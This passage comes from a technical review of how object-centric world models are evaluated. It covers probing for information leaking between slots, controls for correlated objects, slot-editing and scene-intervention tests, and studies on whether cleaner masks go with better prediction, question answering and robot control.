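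GOLeWM's results allow a rough check of this condition. Slot 3 contains the block's position almost exactly, so a linear probe on it can use any linear correlation between the positions of the block and the pusher. That probe predicted the pusher's position with a correlation of only 0.688, so the correlation between the two positions is unlikely to be much higher. The limit should be about the same when predicting the block from the pusher. If slot 1 contained only the pusher's position, a probe on it should therefore score at most about 0.69 for the block, but it scored 0.873. In the first run, the corresponding figures were 0.682 and 0.794.

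This suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. A slot stores position in many numbers, some of which may be nonlinear functions of that position. A linear probe could combine these numbers to predict the block better than it could from the pusher's two coordinates.

The evidence is clearer in the third run, where a probe on one slot predicted the pusher's position with a correlation of 0.996 and the block's with 0.998. In the first two runs, even a more flexible probe on the block's slot could not predict the pusher's position with a correlation above 0.71, so the block's position clearly doesn't determine the pusher's. The slot in the third run must therefore contain both positions. Every run had a mask that highlighted the pusher, so finding such a mask doesn't guarantee that the objects are represented separately. The third run also had the highest planning success, 98.3 per cent.

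Correlated training data can also cause real leakage. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained thousands of image models on data in which two properties, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, tended to vary together. The models often mixed these properties in their representations. These models did not use slots, but a slot model could learn a similar shortcut when the pusher and block move together. Finding that the objects are correlated therefore doesn't rule out leakage.

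### Controls for correlated objects

The most direct control is to render scenes in which the simulator places the pusher and the block at independent random positions, then train new probes on the frozen model's slots. If the pusher's slot still predicts the block, correlation between their positions can't be the reason. Dittadi and colleagues used datasets whose objects have independent properties, so their scores are less exposed to this problem. On PushT, some dependence would remain because the two objects can't overlap. The encoder might also handle unusual arrangements differently, so it would help to check the masks and the probes for each slot's own object on the new frames.

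If an old probe's score drops sharply on these frames, the probe had relied on the pusher and block being close together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing probes on unfamiliar data because they can pick up accidental correlations.

When new scenes aren't available, a researcher can train a baseline probe to predict the block from the pusher's true position. If the baseline scores 0.87, the pusher slot's 0.873 is no evidence of leakage. The baseline should be able to learn nonlinear relationships, for the reason given above, and its input should include everything the slot is supposed to describe.

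Comparing two scores can still miss leakage. Suppose the pusher's slot stored only whether the block was to the pusher's left or right. The slot alone would predict the block's position poorly, and the baseline would beat it, although the slot contains something that the pusher's position doesn't reveal. Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed for language models, solves this by giving the probe both inputs:

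$$\text{score}(\text{pusher position and slot})-\text{score}(\text{pusher position alone})$$

In the example, knowing the side would improve the prediction, so the difference would be positive. Hewitt and colleagues found that the choice of method can change the conclusion. In an ordinary comparison, the language model RoBERTa seemed to lose information about parts of speech in later layers. Using conditional probing, they found that it lost only the information already available from the individual words.

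Another reason to use a weak probe is that a powerful one may learn the task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by giving each word a random label in place of its real part of speech. A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the random labels much easier to memorise.

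For slots, a researcher can run a control by shuffling the true positions between frames and training the probe again. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* compares probe errors with the error of such a control. However, neither using a weak probe nor shuffling rules out that the probe relies on correlation between objects. A linear probe can exploit a linear correlation, and shuffling destroys that correlation along with every other relationship between slots and positions.

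An untrained encoder is another useful comparison, because even random features can preserve a lot of the image. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested a vision model on drawings with several people and animals. Linear probes explained 88 per cent of the variation in position with the trained model, and 66 per cent with an untrained copy after adjusting the probe's settings. They recommend also predicting the features from the objects, to measure how much of the representation the objects account for. In one simulation, the true positions could be read out of a random network almost perfectly, but they explained only about a fifth of its variance. For the pusher's slot, the equivalent test would measure how much of the slot's variance the block explains after accounting for the pusher.

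### What a probe score leaves open

Even if all the controls confirm that the pusher's slot contains the block's position, GOLeWM's predictor might not use that copy, since the block's own slot encodes the position better. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language models can encode properties that their task doesn't require. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied a network that predicts a pendulum's motion. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy almost perfectly, but replacing the energy value that the probe had found barely affected the predicted next state.

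Probes can also miss differences that matter for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of LeWorldModel on PushT. The versions' probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$, while their planning success ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent. The planner ranks actions by distances between vectors, and two models can encode the same information with different distances between their vectors.

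A low score is ambiguous too, because the slot may contain the information but the probe may be too simple to extract it. In GOLeWM's first run, a linear probe on one slot reached a correlation of only 0.522 for the pusher's position and 0.763 for the block's. A probe with a hidden layer reached 0.968 and 0.991. In the second run, the same change raised the background slot's score for the block from 0.884 to 0.986. The improvement may not come entirely from the hidden layer, because the stronger probe also rescaled all the inputs to a similar size, which could have helped with slots that vary very little.

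Angles are hard for linear probes to predict as a single number. A block turned by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one turned by 1 degree, but the numbers are far apart, so a probe could score badly even if the slot represents the rotation perfectly. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle instead would remove the jump between 359 and 0 degrees.

The test data can also cause a low score. C-SWM had an $R^2$ of −0.04 on *Ms. Pac-Man*, which is worse than always guessing the average position. Racah and Chandar suspect that the ghosts moved little because the random player stayed in roughly the same place. Before concluding that a slot contains no information about an object, a researcher should check that the object moved enough in the recordings and that a probe on all the slots together can find it.

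## What happens when slots or scenes are changed

A probe can find the monster's position in the player's slot, but it can't show whether the model uses that information. Testing this requires changing something and seeing what else changes. If the player's slot represents only the player, editing it should change the player in the decoded picture but not the monster or the walls. Moving the monster in the input frame should leave the player's slot unchanged. In later predicted frames, the player should react to the change only if it would in the real game. A picture of the masks for one frame can't test any of this because it doesn't show what the model would have done with a slightly different frame.

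### A precedent from game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found the same problem with saliency maps of agents that play Atari games. Of the 90 papers they searched, 11 made a total of 46 claims that relied on such maps. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered explanations of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

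Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new frame. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, a saliency map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks. This fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that were the reason, the highlighted region should have followed the tunnel when they shifted the bricks sideways. But the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern.

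In *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, randomised it, reset it and made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the score stayed about as salient as before. They also found no consistent relationship between an enemy's salience and its distance from the player, despite the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached. Moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their salience.

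People can reason the same way about object masks, working back from a picture to a representation that might have produced it. Atrey and colleagues recommend wording claims so that an experiment could refute them. For a mask, such a claim might be that the player's slot contains only the player, so moving the monster won't change that slot. The earlier example of objects A and B resembles the *Amidar* result, because the mask stayed the same while the contents of the slot changed.

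The comparison with saliency maps is limited, because the agent never uses a saliency map. Researchers produce the map afterwards, often by changing the pixels. But a model uses detector masks and attention masks in its computation. A slot-based predictor doesn't use decoder masks, so they are closer to saliency maps.

### Editing a slot and decoding the result

The simplest intervention requires a model with a decoder. The researcher encodes a frame and changes one slot, either by adding a small offset to one of its numbers or by replacing the whole slot with one from another frame. They then decode the original and edited sets of slots and subtract one image from the other. The difference should cover where the object was and where it is now, along with any shadows and reflections.

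*SIMONe* (Kabra, Zoran and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example of offsets, which researchers call latent traversals. The model takes a whole video as input and infers one vector per object, fixed for the length of the video, and one vector per frame for the camera and lighting. In videos of a simulated playroom, changing single numbers in an object's vector altered its colour, size, position or identity. When the researchers changed the position of some shelves, the shelves slid along the wall rather than into the room. They couldn't turn a rubber duck into a chest of drawers, because chests of drawers always stood against a wall in the training data.

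Kabra and colleagues took this as a further sign of a well-structured representation. It also shows how much the decoder contributes. Nothing in the offset encoded that shelves belong against a wall, but the decoder had only ever drawn them there. The shelves' vector didn't need to store the wall either, since every playroom had the same L-shaped layout, which the decoder could learn. A plausible picture after an edit is therefore evidence about the slot and the decoder together, and a decoder that always draws plausible rooms may hide the effects of a badly mixed slot.

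This is less of a concern in their second test, which combined the object vectors from one video with the frame vectors from another. The decoder drew the first video's objects, moving along the same paths, from the second video's camera positions. Probe results were consistent with these images. An object's own vector and the time predicted its position well, while the vectors of all the other objects together did not help.

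Singh and colleagues built each slot from blocks that each learn one property, so they could swap only the colour blocks of two objects, or only the shape blocks. In their examples, the objects exchanged the chosen property and kept their others.

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, swapped whole object vectors between images of simple shapes. The old object disappeared, the new one appeared, and the rest of the scene stayed the same. This was partly expected, because they had trained the model to produce realistic images from mixed sets of vectors. A more informative comparison is with a version they trained under a mixing rule designed for properties of the whole image. In that version, swapping a single vector changed several objects at once. A small network that predicted each object's shape from the vectors was right 65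 per cent of the time for that version and 87 per cent for the normal one.

Swaps can also reveal information that object masks cannot. Artistic style, for example, affects every pixel, so no object mask can show where a model stores it. Jung and colleagues rendered scenes in four artistic styles and swapped only the vector meant to hold the style. A classifier recognised the intended style in 96.5 per cent of the resulting pictures. For LSD, an earlier slot model, the figure was 9.5 per cent even with the most favourable choice of slot, although its slots described the objects' shapes and colours well.

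But these edits cannot reveal information that the decoder ignores and the predictor may still use, so the next test has to involve the predictor.

### Removing a slot and rolling the model forward

To test the dynamics, a researcher can encode the recent frames and run the predictor for several steps with the same actions, once with all the slots and once without the monster's slot, then compare the player's predicted paths. If the model has no decoder, a probe can read the positions. The paths should differ only if the monster would have affected the player's path.

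The effect of replacing a slot can depend on what replaces it. A vector of zeros, like a wall mask set to zero, may be unlike anything in the model's training. Atrey and colleagues make the same criticism of saliency methods that grey out or blur pixels, which create frames the game could never produce. A better replacement is a slot that the model uses to represent the absence of an object. Jung and colleagues found such an empty vector in their model, and swapping it in removed an object from the picture. As a control, one can replace the monster's slot with its slot from another frame where the monster is in the same place and state. If the player's path still changes, the replacement procedure itself is disturbing the model.

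*Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a removal test on a model that answers a yes-or-no question about physics videos. Masking the slot of the object in question changed the model's raw score by 0.68 on average, compared with 0.17 for an irrelevant slot and 0.09 for a random-slot control. The answers therefore depended on the right slot. But masking a slot that held that object and two others would also have a large effect, so such a slot would pass this test too. Among the 421 videos where "no" was correct, masking raised the number of wrong "yes" answers from 124 to 240, so the model was not simply answering "no" more often. This increase could be a sensible response to missing information or a reaction to an unfamiliar input.

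Removing a slot is also ambiguous because it could mean that the object is hidden or that it is gone. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) explains this using C-JEPA, a world model that learns by inferring hidden slots from visible ones. Hiding a slot changes the model's input but not what happens in the world, so a model trained this way would treat a missing monster slot as a monster that is out of sight rather than gone. It might then reasonably predict that the player will still stop where the monster was.

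In *FORCE*, Sood and Lee (2026) avoid this ambiguity by removing a relation instead of an object. Their scenes contain four moving shapes and two invisible springs, each pulling on a pair of shapes. The model watches 16 frames, infers a vector for each pair and turns it into a force. Setting that force to zero simulates removing the spring. Sood and Lee then compare how the edit changes each object's path in the model's prediction with how the same edit changes it in the simulator. The score is the average cosine between these changes, so 1 means that every object's path changed in the right direction. Comparing the changes matters because, for three of their four kinds of edit, the model's ordinary prediction error was at least four times the true effect of the edit.

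On new videos, the scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 depending on the edit. Editing the wrong pair gave scores near zero, so the responses were specific to the pair. When Sood and Lee trained the same design on exact positions, the scores rose to 0.57–0.85, so most of the shortfall came from errors in locating the objects. The model took each object's position from the centre of its attention mask, which was off by 3.8 pixels on average in frames 224 pixels wide. In a separate test with artificial noise, the model did worse than assuming free motion once the error passed about 1.7 pixels. A mask can be on the right object and look good in a figure but still be too imprecise to predict the effect of an edit.

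Small edits were the hardest. When Sood and Lee removed a spring, the score was 0.42 for the fifth of cases with the largest true effects and slightly negative for the fifth with the smallest. Inspectors therefore face a trade-off, because a small change may be lost in noise while a large one may take the model outside its training data.

### Changing the scene and measuring selectivity

Changing the scene avoids artificial slots. The evaluator renders a frame, moves or recolours one object in the simulator, renders the frame again, and encodes both versions. If the model uses several frames, the change has to appear in all of them, or the object will seem to jump or change colour between frames. Slots that start from random vectors should start from the same ones both times, or they may differ even when the frames are identical. The evaluator also has to check that no objects have swapped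 slots. Zhu and colleagues changed how objects looked in *Monster Kong*, but they did this to test OODP's accuracy, not to see which masks responded.

Let $d_{ij}$ be the average distance that slot $i$ moves when only object $j$ changes. A simple measure of selectivity is the share of a slot's total response that its own object causes:

$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{d_{ii}}{\sum_j d_{ij}}$$

It is 1 if the slot responds only to its own object. With three objects, a slot that responds equally to all of them scores 1/3. Suppose an inspector moves the player, the monster and a section of wall by eight pixels each and finds these average changes:

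| Slot | Player moved | Monster moved | Wall moved | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Monster | 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Wall | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.50 |

When the monster moves, the player's slot changes a fifth as much as when the player moves, so it contains some information about the monster. Correlation could explain such a result from a probe, but not here, because the monster moved while the player stayed still. The wall's slot looks worst, but this may only be because the player and the monster leave moving holes in its mask. Recolouring the monster doesn't change its hole, so if the wall's slot still responds, the shape of the hole isn't the cause.

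Dividing by each slot's own total keeps slots with small values from being at a disadvantage. The measure still depends on the size and kind of change, so evaluations should use several changes and report the whole table. *GDLAM* (2026) uses a similar table for a model that splits its action code into groups. It alters one group and measures how much the decoded features change in each group's region, relative to the usual size of the features there.

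When a slot responds to the wrong object, the cause is often that the encoder has already mixed information between objects. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) compares two ways of describing part of an image with a pretrained network. In late masking, the network processes the whole image and then averages the features under the part's mask, much as a slot does. In early masking, the network can't exchange information between parts at any layer. Early masking made the descriptions considerably more specific to their parts, which means that the features averaged in late masking included information from outside the mask, even when the mask was tidy. An inspector could check whether this happens to the player's slot by masking the rest of the frame before encoding it and seeing whether the slot still changes when the monster does.

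### Telling leakage from physical interaction

Moving a distant monster shouldn't affect the player's slot in the current frame. It may affect the slot in later frames, because objects act on each other. For example, if monsters block the player's way, a moved monster could stop a player who would otherwise move two pixels to the right. Running the simulator with and without the change shows which responses in the slot are legitimate.

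| Change to the monster | True effect on the player's move | Predicted effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, but still far away | 0 | 0 | The model correctly predicts no effect |
| Moved, but still far away | 0 | −1 | Leakage, or wrongly learned dynamics |
| Moved into the player's way | −2 | −2 | The model correctly predicts the interaction |
| Moved into the player's way | −2 | 0 | The model misses the interaction |

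A correct prediction doesn't show whether the predictor read the monster's position from the monster's slot or from a leaked copy in the player's slot. Mixing slots from the two versions of the scene can separate these possibilities. One mixture combines the player's slot from the scene with the distant monster and the monster's slot from the scene where it blocks the way. If the predicted player stops, the predictor used the monster's slot, and if the player walks on, it relied on the copy. In the opposite mixture, the player should stop only if the predictor relies on the copy. The same test on GOLeWM would show whether its predictor uses the information about the block that probes found in the pusher's slot.

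The timing of a change also helps distinguish leakage between slots from interaction between objects. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) keeps the history of a two-object scene the same, changes one object's velocity at a single moment, and rolls the model forward. The other object's position and velocity are unchanged at that moment, so any immediate change in a slot meant to describe only that other object would suggest leakage. A change that begins when the objects meet probably reflects an interaction.

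Resani and Shi use timing to train a model. They save a simulator's state, run it once with an action and once with a reference action, and compare the two futures. Objects that change at once are the action's direct targets, while those that change later are responding to something else. In an artificial system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, a model that had to send each action to a single slot always chose an irrelevant slot. Training on the immediate differences raised its success at finding the right object to 99.95 per cent. Both models picked a single slot, so their choices looked equally tidy.

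This method needs frames that are close enough together in time. In a second artificial system, effects passed from one object to the next around a ring. The order of the responses identified the direct links perfectly (an F1 score of 1) when each frame covered one step. When each frame covered four steps, several objects had already changed by the next frame, so the score fell to 0.25. In a video with a low frame rate, a monster that bumps into the player between two frames would look the same as one whose position had leaked.

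### Masks made by intervention

Researchers can also use interventions to produce masks. Jung and colleagues needed to do this because their encoder has no Slot Attention and so doesn't produce the usual attention masks. To find the region that belongs to one vector, they insert the vector into the representations of many random images and decode the results. If the vector describes a red cube, the cube should appear in every decoded image while everything else varies. They locate the object by combining how much the decoded images vary at each pixel with how far they are from the original image there. The resulting mask shows where the vector affects the decoder's output, regardless of what the encoder attended to.

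They used these masks to match vectors with labelled objects. To score segmentation, they trained a separate small decoder on the frozen vectors and used its masks. On CLEVR's simple scenes, FG-ARI was 91.2 but mBO only 26.7, because the masks included some of the background around each object. Jung and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since the background is always the same and swapping the vectors still works. Their swaps support this, so the result is a good example of poor outlines that don't indicate mixed objects. On a version of CLEVR with textured objects, LSD's attention masks had an FG-ARI of 46.5, while masks decoded from the same slots with this decoder reached 71.6.

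Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, find objects without any slots. Their model, PSI, learned from three million video clips to predict both the appearance of image patches and their optical flow, meaning how far and in which direction each patch moves. To segment an object, they choose a point on it and tell the model that this point moves in a certain way while the camera stays still. PSI then fills in the motion of the rest of the scene. They repeat this with $N$ such virtual pokes $v_j$ and average the agreement between each poke and the predicted flow $\hat f_j$ at every pixel $p$:

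$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\cdot\hat f_j(p)$$

Suppose a researcher pokes the player three pixels to the right and then three to the left. Each pixel's score is its movement multiplied by the poke, averaged over the two pokes, with rightward counted as positive. The player's pixels move in the direction of the poke both times, so they score (9 + 9)/2 = 9. The wall doesn't move and scores 0. A monster that walks three pixels to the right both times scores (9 − 9)/2 = 0. Keeping only pixels that score above a threshold leaves the player.

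Venkatesh and colleagues tested PSI on SpelkeBench, a set of images whose labels mark things that move together. Given a point on each object and using eight pokes, PSI had a mean IoU of 0.68. SAM2, a segmentation model trained on human annotations, scored 0.62, the best other self-supervised model 0.57, and a slot model 0.25. SAM2 often picked out differently textured parts that can't move on their own. When the models had to find the objects without points, PSI's overlap was lower than SAM2's (0.57 against 0.68), but SAM2 proposed many more segments that matched no object. The F1 score, which penalises these extra segments, was 0.38 for PSI, 0.17 for SAM2 and 0.36 for the best other self-supervised model.

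Separate objects can move together. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom object in a stack, PSI predicted that everything resting on it would move too. The prediction is physically correct, but a mask made from that poke could include the whole stack. Poking each object in turn can separate them. If moving the bottom block also moves the top one, but moving the top block leaves the bottom one in place, the model treats them as two objects, one supporting the other. PSI's masks are direct evidence of how its predictions group pixels, but they don't show that the model stores each object in its own place.

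## Whether better masks go with better prediction and planning

Researchers mostly build world models to predict and plan, but doing these well doesn't by itself confirm that a model with clean masks represents objects separately. A model can have clean masks and perform poorly, or perform well without clean masks, and each combination has more than one explanation.

| | Good performance | Poor performance |
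|---|---|---|
| Clean masks | The slots may be separate, or they may leak in ways that don't hurt the task | The slots may leak, or the predictor, planner or policy may be at fault |
| Messy masks | The outlines may be poor but the contents separate, or the task may not need separate objects | The slots may mix objects, or a weak image encoder may have caused both problems |

Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, found three of these combinations. They pretrained several slot models on images, then trained agents to act on the slots. Most tasks used simple 2D scenes that slot models can segment well. When the agent had to find the object that differed from the rest, all but one of the pretrained slot models worked about as well as giving the agent the simulator's true state, while representations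 based on fixed image regions failed. When the agent had to push an object past others to a goal, Slot Attention failed, although the scenes were just as simple. SLATE, a slot model with a transformer decoder, succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, as did an ordinary convolutional network without slots.

In a 3D task with a robot finger, SLATE's masks sometimes split objects between slots and captured the finger badly. The agent using SLATE still learned faster and succeeded more often than agents whose representations had no slots. With MONet on textured objects, poor masks went with poor prediction, as the masks followed colour and the slots were worse for predicting objects' properties.

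### Evidence that mask scores predict usefulness

Dittadi and colleagues found the clearest link between better masks and more useful slots. They trained four kinds of slot model ten times on each of five synthetic datasets, for a total of 200 models. In every dataset, a higher ARI went with better predictions of the objects' properties from their slots. ARI was generally a better guide to the quality of these predictions than reconstruction error. Two other segmentation scores, which like mBO use each object's best overlap, gave inconsistent results.

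They also gave one object in a scene an unfamiliar colour, shape or texture. Predictions for that object often became much worse, but predictions for the other objects barely changed. Separate slots would produce this result, although a small leak between slots might not affect the predictions enough to show up.

Predictions from autoencoders trained for comparison, which store the whole image in one vector, were usually worse, but not always by much. The vectors apparently contained the information in a form that was harder to use.

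### Answering questions from slots

In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained 684 networks on a harder task, answering questions such as how many small green objects share a material with the purple cube. On synthetic scenes with textured objects, a slot model called STEVE had the worst reconstructions and poor segmentation, but the second-highest accuracy. An improved version of Slot Attention had the second-highest ARI but did not answer well. Models whose slots were better for predicting object properties tended to answer better, so the contents of the slots mattered, even though ARI was a poor guide to them.

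In February 2026, *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* took a similar approach but used large language models to answer the questions. Each slot model summarises a photograph in seven slots. A small network converts the slots into input for the language model, and both the small network and the language model are trained to answer questions about images. Researchers can then use many sets of questions without retraining. The table compares four slot models on COCO photographs and VQAv2 questions.

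| Model | mBO | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 36.1 | 61.0 |
| mFRESA (the paper's own model) | 32.2 | 65.8 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 28.4 | 63.8 |
| StableLSD | 25.7 | 62.1 |

The paper concludes that object-discovery scores are weak proxies for usefulness, and reports a rank correlation of −0.2 between mIoU and correct answers across four models. Four models are too few to establish that conclusion, since 22 of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation at least that far from zero. The three models other than FT-DINOSAUR rank in the same order on both measures.

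FT-DINOSAUR is also the only one of the four that retrained its pretrained image encoder. The paper suggests that this may have made the encoder less general. If so, the weaker answers had little to do with the masks. In another test with eight models, the correlation between mIoU and accuracy was 0.35 with one language model and 0.50 with another. The best masks therefore don't guarantee the most useful slots, though mask quality may still matter.

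Accuracy also has problems as a measure of representation. The smaller language model still answered 44.7 per cent of the VQAv2 questions correctly when it was given random noise instead of slots. On yes-or-no questions about hypothetical changes to a scene, noise did better than every real image representation. DINOv2's patch features, which aren't grouped into objects, beat every slot model on VQAv2 with 71.2 per cent, although they gave the language model 196 vectors instead of seven.

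### Right answers from the wrong slots

The paper describes two failures that can go unnoticed when masks and answers are scored separately. In localisation fragmentation, the model captures what an object is, but the object's mask fits it badly. In representation fragmentation, several slots encode one object, so an answer about that object may depend on slots whose masks lie mostly outside it.

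To detect both, the paper introduces attribution-aware grounded accuracy, or AwGA. For $N$ questions with correct answers $y_i$ and model answers $\hat y_i$,

$$\mathrm{AwGA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)\;\mathrm{mIoU}\big(\mathrm{Top}_{K_i}(A_i),\,G_i\big)$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $G_i$ is the labelled mask of the $K_i$ objects needed to answer the question. $\mathrm{Top}_{K_i}(A_i)$ combines the masks of the $K_i$ slots with the most influence on the answer. A slot's influence is how much a small change in the slot changes the output.

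Suppose the model is asked what colour the monster is and correctly answers "purple". The monster covers 100 pixels. Its slot's mask covers 80 of them and 20 pixels of wall, so the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. If the monster's slot influenced the answer most, the answer scores 0.67. If the player's slot also contained the monster's colour and influenced the answer more, the answer scores 0, because the player's mask doesn't touch the monster. Ordinary accuracy is 1 in both cases. An older score, grounded accuracy, would be 0.67 in both cases because it measures mask overlap but not which slot the answer depended on.

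With the smaller language model, mFRESA answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly. Its grounded accuracy was 39.2 per cent and its AwGA 13.9 per cent, the highest of the eight models. Dividing these two scores by the share of correct answers gives an average overlap of 0.58 for the model's masks in general, but only 0.21 for the masks of the most influential slots. So a good mask for an object doesn't reliably show which slot the language model uses to answer questions about it.

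The size of this gap is uncertain, because the response to a small change may not show what would happen if the slot were missing. Calculating influence a different way lowered the scores further, to between 7.6 and 9.5 per cent for the six models tested, but ranked the models similarly. AwGA also misses some leakage. If the monster's slot also contained the player's colour, a question about the monster could still receive full credit.

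### The case against object discovery as a goal

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that researchers should stop treating object discovery as the main challenge, because segmentation models trained on labelled masks already do it much better than slot models. On MOVi-E, rendered scenes with 11 to 23 objects, one such segmentation model had an mBO of 63.8 without training on those scenes, while the best slot model had 29.9. Rubinstein and colleagues propose cutting out each object with its mask, encoding it separately, and testing whether this helps with practical tasks.

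One test used photographs whose backgrounds mislead image classifiers. In one dataset, an ordinary classifier was right 91.9 per cent of the time. Showing it only the main object raised accuracy to 95.2 per cent when the true label helped to select the object's mask, but lowered it to 88.6 per cent when selection was automatic. The same good masks could therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how the object's mask was selected.

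The segmentation model's masks also consistently led to better classification than FT-DINOSAUR's. Mask quality directly affects classification here because the classifier never sees the pixels outside the mask. A slot's mask doesn't have this direct effect, since the encoder may already have mixed information from outside the mask into the slot.

Rubinstein and colleagues also explain that object discovery became the usual test because nobody knows the true variables that describe each object in real photographs, so researchers check masks and decoded slots instead. Object discovery can still be useful evidence about a representation, even if it is the wrong final goal.

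### Good predictions that didn't lead to good control

In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) expected that representing objects separately would help a simulated robot learn to lift things. Their model, DLPWM, represents a scene as particles, each with a position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. It predicts how the particles will change after an action, and a policy learns from these predictions. They compared it with DreamerV3, a leading world model that doesn't divide the scene into objects.

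The table shows LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where lower is better. The predictions cover 15 steps.

| Test | DreamerV3, reconstruction | DLPWM, reconstruction | DreamerV3, prediction | DLPWM, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Several kinds of object | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| New combinations of shape and colour | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

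DLPWM reconstructed frames better than DreamerV3 and predicted them about as well, but policies using its particles did worse on the cube task than DreamerV3's. The particle-based policies learned to reach the cube within 100,000 steps, then struggled to grasp and lift it.

Ferraro and colleagues looked for the cause by examining 39 moments of contact. The numbers describing an object's position, size and appearance began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched it. They suspect that the approaching arm disturbed the object's particle and gave the policy unreliable information just when it needed to be precise. A change before contact suggests leakage, but the arm may also have hidden part of the object from the camera.

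The diagnosis is still a hypothesis. Ferraro and colleagues trained each model only twice. They propose smoothing the particles over time as a next step, but didn't test whether this would fix the policy. If the diagnosis is right, image scores could easily fail to show the problem, because a brief error in a small object affects few pixels.

### Particles used for control

Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026) had more success with particles in *Latent Particle World Models*. Their model, LPWM, learns from video without recorded actions. It infers a latent action for each particle, a code of seven numbers that accounts for the particle's change between frames. The gripper and a cube can therefore have different codes. Another part of the model learns to propose codes from past frames and, if available, an image of the goal.

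To control a robot, Daniel and colleagues froze LPWM and trained a small network to translate its latent actions into robot commands. Given a goal image, LPWM generates a sequence leading towards it, and the robot carries out the resulting commands. The table shows success rates on PandaPush, where a simulated arm pushes cubes into the arrangement shown in a goal image.

| Method | Representation | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes |
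|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | Whole-image codes | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Diffuser | Whole-image codes | 36.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| EIT+BC | Particles | 89.0 | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| EC Diffusion Policy | Particles | 88.7 | 38.8 | 66.8 |
| EC Diffuser | Particles | 94.8 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| LPWM | Particles | 92.7 | 74.0 | 62.1 |

With one cube, VQ-BeT did about as well as the best particle methods. With three, both methods without particles almost always failed, which is good evidence that object structure can help when there are several objects. But the particle methods' success rates on three cubes ranged from 14.0 to 89.4 per cent, so the policy mattered a great deal too. LPWM was at a disadvantage because it used one model for all three tasks, while the other methods trained a separate policy for each.

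On another set of five robot tasks, LPWM succeeded 100, 6, 89, 3 and 0 per cent of the time, an average of 40 per cent. The best competing method averaged 49 per cent.

Daniel and colleagues built a version of the model that used fixed image patches instead of particles. On Bridge, a dataset of real robot videos, a measure of the difference between generated and real video was 146.9 with patches and 47.8 with particles. On BAIR, another robot dataset, the scores were almost identical, at 164.4 and 163.9. The control experiments didn't include the patch version, so they don't show how much of LPWM's success was due to its particles.

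Each particle in LPWM stays near the part of the image where it started, so different particles may represent a cube as it crosses the screen. LPWM doesn't need one particle to follow the cube throughout. A test that required this would count the change of particles as a failure, even when the robot completed its task.

### Why the studies disagree

The tasks differ in how much of the representation they use. Dittadi and colleagues predicted an object's properties from a single slot, so splitting a car between two slots would lower the score. The question-answering networks took all the slots as input and could combine the two parts.

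The range of models compared also affects the result. Dittadi and colleagues' 200 models differed widely in how well they separated objects, while the four models in the 2026 comparison were all built on the same pretrained features. When every model separates objects fairly well, other differences, such as whether training altered the encoder, can affect the answers more.

The data also differ. In Dittadi and colleagues' synthetic scenes, each object's properties were independent of the others'. In photographs, a road makes a car more likely, so a model can answer some questions from context. Texture alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since Papa and colleagues found that ARI still predicted how useful slots were even when objects were textured.

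It may seem contradictory that ARI predicts property scores and property scores predict correct answers, but ARI doesn't predict correct answers. Correlations don't have to carry over in this way. If the first two were both 0.7, the third could be anywhere between

$$0.7^2-(1-0.7^2)=-0.02 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7^2+(1-0.7^2)=1$$

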